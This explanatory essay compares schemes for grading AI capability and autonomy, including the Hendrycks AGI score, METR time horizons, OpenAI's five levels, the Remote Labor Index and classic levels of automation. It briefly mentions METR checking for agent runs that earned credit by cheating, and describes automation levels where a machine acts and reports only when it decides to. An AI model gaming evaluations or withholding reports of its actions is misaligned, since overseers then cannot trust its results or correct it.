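Hendrycks and colleagues produce a single "AGI score" from 0% to 100%. They took the abilities it measures from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

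They derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. The table shows the points two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
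| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it, such as a user's preferences or the plot of a story. Retrieval is a separate domain because it covers recalling knowledge the model already has, quickly and without making things up.

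OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the project's website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks rather than an automatic test, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, though two graders may disagree.

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of 100 possible points, not that it outperformed 57% of people or was 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort. The score depends on how mental abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, and merging them into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score to about 65%. Speed, which has no weight in Google DeepMind's list, makes up a tenth of the score here, so faster chips could raise a model's AGI score without improving its reasoning.

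*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the score's authority rests only partly on psychological theory. Psychologists developed that theory for people and had no stake in any verdict about AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and adapted the tests to machines, and those choices need to be disclosed separately. The paper also finds it unclear whether a system could qualify if it performed well only when prompted.

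The score measures "human-level" AI, not what Hendrycks and colleagues call "economy-level" AI. It leaves out specialised professional know-how, and they say it does not directly predict automation. A model that scores zero for memory storage could still do a great deal of paid programming, and a system with full marks might need training before it could do a particular job.

### Jagged profiles

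GPT-5's scores, which range from 10 out of 10 in mathematics to 0 in memory storage, show a jagged profile, meaning that one system has both very strong and very weak abilities. People have uneven abilities too, but someone who can write a sophisticated computer program can usually also check whether it does what it is meant to do. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often set up positions that are impossible in chess. They could have caught the error with chess software the program already used.

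Mineault and colleagues argue that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Text and images record what people do, but contain much less about how people monitor their own thinking or change their minds. Mineault and colleagues also found that these abilities were heavily under-represented in the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published with three models. A grade that averages the available tests effectively gives a weight of zero to any ability they leave out.

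An average can mislead users even when the tests cover everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge and its guesses to the gaps between them. If gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average gap is 5 metres. But 20% of the distance across the bridge is over short gaps and 80% is over long ones, so the average that a person crossing it experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers an average gap over 6 metres unsafe would wrongly accept the bridge based on the 5-metre figure. Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which is much safer, but 80% of the walk would still be over the longer ones.

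In Gans's model, a user who knows where a system is reliable can use it for the less risky tasks and avoid the riskier ones, and so gains from a system that would be too risky to use blindly. This supports publishing a system's whole profile of abilities. But the comparison assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly across the system's strong and weak areas, and people who have learned where a system is weak will give it other tasks.

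Ten scores may still be too coarse, because performance can vary within a single ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study co-authored by Burnell, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

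These failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in earlier trials. The drop still shows that graders must choose another aggregation rule, for combining several attempts at the same task. Human tests rarely need such a rule, because a person who can count four mugs today can almost always count them tomorrow.

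### Replacing the plain average

The most common objection to the Hendrycks score is that it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. The speed score adds nine points to its total, yet Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent. Reynolds also objects to testing each system only once, because a single test cannot show whether the system keeps an ability over time.

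Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that penalise imbalance. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

where p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. At p = –1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 90 and 10, these four give 50, 30, 18 and 10. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) for all values of p from –1 to 1, which avoids having to pick one.

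On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati started from a GPT-5 total one point higher than the current one.) Fourati supports the lower figures with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

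Zeros are also a problem for the new measure, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would give about 39%. The difference comes only from the choice of replacement, since GPT-5's measured score for memory storage is zero in both cases. Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The plain average rises by three points, but the geometric mean rises to about 55%. The geometric mean exposes a weakness that the plain average hides, but a single domain largely determines the result.

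Minimum scores are a simpler remedy. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) includes a small set of cognitive tests, each with its own pass mark. Two of the pass marks are at the human median. A system cannot make up for failing one test by doing well on another, and readers can see which test it failed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids the problem by not combining the scores. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, are nine separate five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction. Level 5 on each scale represents the full range of human ability in that area. Unlike the Hendrycks score, the indicators also cover physical skills, including handling objects. An education ministry that wants to know how AI might affect language teaching can look at the language scale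 alone. However, the nine grades cannot be used to decide whether a system is AGI, and level 3 for language need not be as impressive as level 3 for vision.

### One system, several grades

Four aggregation rules can give the same system four different results. Suppose testers measure a system on ten abilities against a suitable reference group. It scores at the 95th percentile on eight, the 40th on one and the 10th on the last, where it still does better than an unskilled person. The table grades this system using the thresholds from Google DeepMind's grid.

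| Aggregation rule | Deciding figure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The level reached on at least eight abilities in ten | 95th percentile | Expert |
| The level reached on at least nine abilities in ten | 40th percentile | Emerging |
| The median or better on every ability | Two abilities below the median | Fail |
| The plain average of the percentiles | 81 | Competent |

AGI Society reports that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed such a rule. They would treat success on eight of ten varied tasks as strong evidence of generality. Under a rule of that kind, the system's two weak abilities would not affect the result, even if one of them were memory.

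The last rule in the table is unsound because it averages percentiles directly, and percentiles are ranks, like level numbers. If testers first convert the ten percentiles into standard deviations from the middle, the system's average is 1.16, which corresponds to the 88th percentile on a single ability.

The figure of 88 understates the system's rank among people. Few people are that far above the middle on average across ten abilities, because most are good at some and poor at others. If every pair of abilities had a moderate correlation of 0.5, the system's average would be higher than that of about 94% of people, and the grade would be Expert again. IQ tests likewise rank a person's combined score against other people's. This method is sounder than averaging percentiles, but it still hides the ability at the 10th percentile.

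Most people would fail a rule that requires the median on every ability. Half of all people reach the median on any one ability, but with the same correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would reach it on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would. By the standard of Burnell and colleagues, then, most of their own human sample would have "significant cognitive weaknesses". The rule can still be useful for a system that is supposed to be able to take over anybody's work, because it needs every ability that any of those people use, whereas an employer can give people work that suits them. But a system that passed would be a better all-rounder than most people, so calling it "average" would be misleading.

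### Whether "human level" describes the system

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has established a standard list of tasks, a way to combine the results or a limit on the resources a system may use. Majumdar concludes that the phrase expresses a "sociological comparison" and cannot define a property of the system. People are also not strictly general, since they do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for and badly at tasks such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

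Majumdar argues that every claim about AGI should state the tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. The frequencies matter because a system can lose its AGI status if the tasks it fails become slightly more common. The invented system in the table could pass a test that rarely used its two weak abilities and fail another that used them a little more often.

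This is a good argument against saying "human level" without further detail, but the comparison can still be meaningful once someone supplies that detail. "Taller than most adults" is also vague until we know which adults, yet a builder still needs to know how tall people are to choose the height of a door. In AI, testers can determine, for example, whether a program drafts contracts better than the median contract lawyer when both use the same legal database.

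The right people to compare the program with usually depend on the practical question. A law firm deciding whether to buy it should compare it with the lawyers who would otherwise draft the contracts, working with their usual software. For a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, a more useful comparison is with what an untrained person could write alone. The program could fall short of the firm's standard and still help the tenant a great deal.

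## Scales based on the kind and length of work

Some schemes grade systems by the work they do, because a manager may not be able to tell from a system's rank among people what work to give it. OpenAI's five levels sort systems by the kind of work they do, from conversation to running an organisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Remote Labor Index counts the paid freelance projects that an AI agent finishes to a client's standard.

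### OpenAI's five levels

Bloomberg reported on OpenAI's levels within days of the company presenting them to staff in early July 2024. A spokesperson described the tiers, according to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024). In a post on X on 23 July, quoted by the consultancy 311 Institute, the company said it was "developing levels to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and called the levels a work in progress.

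The remaining information is second-hand. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the short descriptions below, which come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. The last column adds details from other press reports.

| Level | Description in the document | Reported detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | None |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
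| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts for a user for several days |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Helps to produce new ideas and adds to human knowledge |
| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | Does all of that work independently |

The doctorate standard appears in Goldman's article, and "several days" appears in a Quartz report. The fuller wording of levels 4 and 5 comes from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, which cautioned that OpenAI had not confirmed that the list was genuine.

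In July 2024 OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. That September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its first reasoning model, o1, had reached level 2. The company has since named its goals after jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern does not clearly fit the 2024 scale, because it carries out tasks like an agent and helps with research like an innovator, but still takes direction from a person.

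### Whether the levels form one order

The levels describe different things. The first two concern what a system can say and work out, the third how independently it acts, the fourth how new its results are, and the fifth how big a job it can do. A system can therefore meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones. AlphaFold's protein predictions help biologists design drugs, which fits the description of level 4, but it can't hold a conversation and so fails level 1.

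A defender could reply that the scale is only for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the mathematical results of 2026 are harder to answer this way. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported. Level 4 requires only that a system "aid in invention", and these models did much more.

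Yet level 3 is still not secure, even at a company whose AI can settle famous conjectures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

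Agents do much better over long periods when a computer can check each step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So the current generation of models arguably meets level 3 in formal mathematics but not in much ordinary software work. A rating on this scale therefore needs to specify both the system and the kind of work.

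Level 5 has a different weakness, because organisations vary so much. A payroll bureau needs accuracy and almost no invention, so an AI could do all its work without reaching level 4. An AI that did all the work of a large chip-design company would be doing more than any individual could, and by some definitions it would be superintelligent. Goldman pointed out in 2024 that neither AGI nor ASI appears on the list, which leaves open whether OpenAI would announce AGI at level 4, level 5 or some later level. Goldman also suspected a commercial motive, since a company "on the cusp" of level 2 looks neither backward nor alarming. Axios raised a more basic objection, that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI and that the companies might just be replacing one vague term with another.

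The scale works better as a product roadmap. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* conceded that levels make sense for any developer, and Quartz reported that OpenAI meant to share them with investors. OpenAI released its products in the order of the levels, with ChatGPT in 2022, o1 in 2024, and agents that browse the web and write software in 2025. That order made technical sense because an agent that cannot reason its way out of an error soon gets stuck. A roadmap can be useful without being true of all AI. But OpenAI chose what to build next, so the order of its releases is weak evidence that abilities must develop that way.

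### Definitions based on economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". This is a high standard because the system must act largely alone and do better than people, whereas other definitions require only that it match them. The charter does not specify how to measure "most", which could be done by occupations, hours or wages. If the measure includes physical work, a system that outperformed people at every desk job might still not meet the definition.

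The amount of "economically valuable" work also changes as machines take it over. Suppose an economy has $60 of bookkeeping and $40 of nursing. An AI system that outperforms every bookkeeper but cannot nurse does better than people at 60% of the work by value. If the system then cuts the price of the same bookkeeping by nine-tenths, bookkeeping is worth $6 and nursing still $40, so the system outperforms people at only 13% of the work by value. It no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even though its abilities have not declined.

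The wording also mattered legally. Goldman reports that in 2024 OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only systems from before that point.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI business, proposed a nearer goal called "artificial capable intelligence", a system that can achieve complex goals in the real world with minimal oversight. His Modern Turing Test would require a system to make $1 million by researching a product, negotiating with manufacturers and running the marketing, while people approved some steps and signed the contracts. That is close to OpenAI's level 3, although a system that ran the whole business would be doing the work of a small organisation. Profit is an unreliable measure of this ability. A mediocre system could pass with one lucky product, and a thousand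 copies of a good system in the same market would drive down one another's profit margins.

### AGI with a time limit

Also in 2023, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested attaching a time limit to the term AGI. A system is a "one-minute AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have one minute for each. A one-hour AGI beats them when they have an hour, and the scale continues up to months and years. The idea is that a system can be better than any expert at answering a question on the spot and still do worse than experts on a month-long project, because long projects require planning, remembering what has been tried and recovering from mistakes. The scale grades a system by how long people need to outperform it, instead of classing it as AGI or not.

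*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, describes METR's time horizon as a practical version of Ngo's idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Both use time as the unit, but Ngo asked about most cognitive tasks, while METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

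METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) counts 228 of them.
2. **Time people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
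3. **Run the AI agent.** It attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it earned credit by cheating.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80%.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person who does not know the project, such as a new employee or a contractor. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour sums do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

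### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

METR's curve is a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the curve falls. Setting P to 80% gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon is two and a half hours and the 99% horizon is about six minutes. With b = 0.5 the 80% horizon is only 38 minutes. Two agents can therefore share the same headline figure and differ greatly in reliability.

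*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model to explain the decline, in which an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each part of a task that would take a human one minute. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

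Chance mistakes explain only some failures, however. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group. Much of the failure comes from particular tasks that the model can't do at all, whereas an employer who hears "50%" may expect it to fail at random.

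The appropriate horizon depends on how much harm a failure would do. An agent that fails half the time can be useful to a programmer whose tests catch every error, but not to a bank that lets it send payments. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

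Horizons have grown fast. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite that January, it was already working on measuring longer horizons, and by May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

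In November METR published a new round of tests, including much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Over a year, seven-month doublings multiply the horizon by about three, and 3.6-month doublings by about ten. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

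The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, so a reported 12 hours could mean anything from 5 to 28. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages include only those who succeeded. METR itself suspects that its horizons are too long, because its testers know less about each project than the staff who would normally do the work.

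Hours, unlike level numbers, can be compared by ratio, since eight hours is twice four. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but the relationship bends for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling a horizon from five minutes to ten may therefore be a different achievement from doubling it from five hours to ten.

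### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's standard tasks have answers that a computer can check, which is the kind of work developers can most easily train models to do. The November tests added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still saw some progress, rating the designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. The same split appears in Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

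There is disagreement about how much the horizon overstates ability at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates horizons from data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their own agents. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, Naam's estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

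Naam inferred those longer figures, which METR did not measure, from an index of benchmark scores, and acknowledges that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. A large gap is still plausible, because real tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a shortfall at another workplace, the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models met the standard expected of employees on tasks from the group's own work.

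### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers instead of making up tasks. They recruited 358 people on the freelance platform Upwork, who had worked more than 2,300 hours there on average, and narrowed an initial 550 projects to 240. The projects, some of which came from other online sources, include 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

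An AI agent gets the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They judge the work as a whole because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look amateurish. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

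The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 95 of the 230 projects that the index keeps private for testing. This rate is more informative to an employer than a percentile because each pass is a complete project that someone had been willing to pay for.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so the 41% figure does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out some kinds of programming, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure that every brief contained all the necessary information, whereas real clients often leave some out. The index does not cover finding customers, working out what they want or revising the result, which are all part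 of a freelancer's work.

The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. If all 95 successes came from the cheaper half of the projects, they would be worth at most $19,000, about 13% of the whole set's value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore separately report the dollars earned.

They also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the projects if clients use the agent wherever it succeeds and a person everywhere else. This assumes that clients know in advance which projects the agent will get right. If every project cost $200 from a freelancer and $5 from an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time, autoflation would be about 40%. But a client who had to try the agent first, spend $50 checking the result and hire a freelancer after each failure would pay an average of $172 per project, saving only 14%.

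## Levels of automation before modern AI

In the 1970s, when no computer could have done a freelancer's job, engineers began grading how decisions and actions were divided between people and machines. This division can change while the machine's ability stays the same. For example, a client who stops checking an AI agent's work and lets it deliver straight to customers gives up the final decision.

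### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the time, people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they proposed their levels of automation to counter this view. The table summarises the version that most later writers quote.

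| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows or ignores the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
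| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Vetoes |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The wording dates from 2000. In the 1978 original, the computer carried out the person's decisions even at the lowest levels, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019).

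At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. Suppose the computer on an undersea vehicle proposes to cut a snagged cable while the operator is out of the room. At level 5 the cable stays uncut, but at level 6 the computer cuts it when the time for a veto runs out. The value of a veto therefore depends on how long the operator has to use it. Two seconds is almost useless to an operator watching several vehicles, while an hour may be nearly as good as requiring approval.

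From level 7 up, the person can't prevent the action. At level 7 they are still informed, and a prompt report helps if the action is reversible, since an operator who hears that the arm has dropped a tool can send the arm back down. At level 8 the operator has to think to ask what happened, and at level 9 they may never find out.

A single number thus covers how many options the computer offers, whose permission it needs and what it reports, although these can vary separately. For example, a computer that waits for approval before every action but keeps no record of the results would be at level 5 for permission and close to level 9 for reporting.

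Critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan wrote in his book that this was never its purpose. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman also cites a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which found levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning research.

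### Four functions instead of one scale

The ten levels describe how a person and a computer choose an action and carry it out. Choosing an action first requires gathering information and working out what it means. A program that warns an air traffic controller about a likely collision is useful but has no obvious place on the list, because it neither suggests an action nor takes one.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the scale into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and acting. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

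A hospital's bedside alarm shows why one number is not enough.

| Function | How the alarm system handles it | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors measure pulse and blood oxygen day and night | High |
| Analysing it | Software compares each reading with a limit and sounds an alarm, but does not look for the cause | Moderate |
| Choosing an action | A nurse or doctor decides what to do | None |
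| Acting | Staff give the drug or the oxygen | None |

An infusion pump has nearly the opposite profile. A doctor examines the patient and chooses the drug and the dose, and the pump delivers the drug for hours. Nobody can say whether the alarm or the pump is more automated overall, because there is no common unit for gathering information and giving drugs. If engineers connected the two so that the readings set the dose, they would also automate the choice of dose. The nurse would then need an approval button, a veto or at least a report, and Sheridan and Verplank's levels would become useful for that function.

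Airlines found the same problem with a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on cockpit automation. Several airlines had begun with rigid levels but dropped them because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. The airlines instead let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had spent several meetings reviewing levels of automation asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

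### The six driving levels

The best-known descendant of these schemes is J3016, the driving standard that the engineering society SAE first issued in 2014.

| Level | What the feature does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No automation | No sustained steering or speed control | Drive |
| 1, Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2, Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct mistakes |
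| 3, Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4, High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5, Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The duty to watch the road moves from the driver to the system between levels 2 and 3. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring continuous human supervision for partial automation (level 2), while conditional automation (level 3) manages all the driving within defined scenarios and returns control when a person needs to intervene. If a level 2 car's cameras fail to detect a lorry across the road, the driver is supposed to notice it. On a level 3 car the driver may be looking elsewhere, so the system has to detect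 when it can't handle a situation and alert the driver in time. Legal liability for a crash is separate and depends on each country's law.

Drivers can easily misjudge which duties they still have. Shneiderman argues that the name "Autopilot" overstates what Tesla's feature can do and encourages drivers to pay less attention. In its report on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised companies for adding automation "because we can" without enough thought for the person in the car.

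SAE's levels classify how a feature divides driving duties between the driver and the system, not how well it drives. A slow, driverless shuttle in a business park can be at level 4. If a system's maker requires the driver to supervise, the system is at level 2, even if it can steer skilfully across a continent. One car can have features at different levels, such as level 3 for motorway traffic jams and level 2 everywhere else. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the standard excludes automatic emergency braking, so a feature that prevents many deaths may not raise a car's level.

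The popular analogy between driving levels and levels of intelligence is therefore loose. Morris and colleagues cited the driving levels as a precedent for their levels of AGI because an agreed set of stages had helped people discuss policy and progress. But a system at their level 3 must perform better than one at level 2, while a car feature at SAE level 3 need not perform better than one at SAE level 2. The driving levels are closer to the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, who treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Quality still matters in practice, since a car that drives badly would soon crash if a company removed its driver.

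### What happens to people as automation rises

The driver of a level 3 car may have to take over just when driving has become difficult. Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants, where operators are expected to step in when conditions become abnormal. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. An operator who has only watched for months is out of practice and must first find out what the system has been doing. Researchers call this being "out of the loop".

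To measure the effect, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed with them. In the second ranking, they treated two versions as tied unless the difference in performance was statistically significant.

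They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from –1 to 1. Three versions make three pairs. If the more automated version gives the better result in all three pairs, tau is 1. If it gives the better result in two pairs and the worse result in the third, tau is (2 – 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The table gives the average across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
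|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | –0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | –0.24 | Lower |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | –0.29 | Lower |

The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and awareness were borderline. Workload fell with automation in six of the 12 experiments that measured it, rose in two and did not differ in four.

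Tau measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much, so these figures can't show whether a particular system is worth automating. That depends on both the size of the effect and how often the system fails. If a more automated version saves two minutes on every job but adds five hours to each recovery, it saves time overall only if it fails less than once in 150 jobs. Comparing time saved and lost is not a suitable test where failures kill people.

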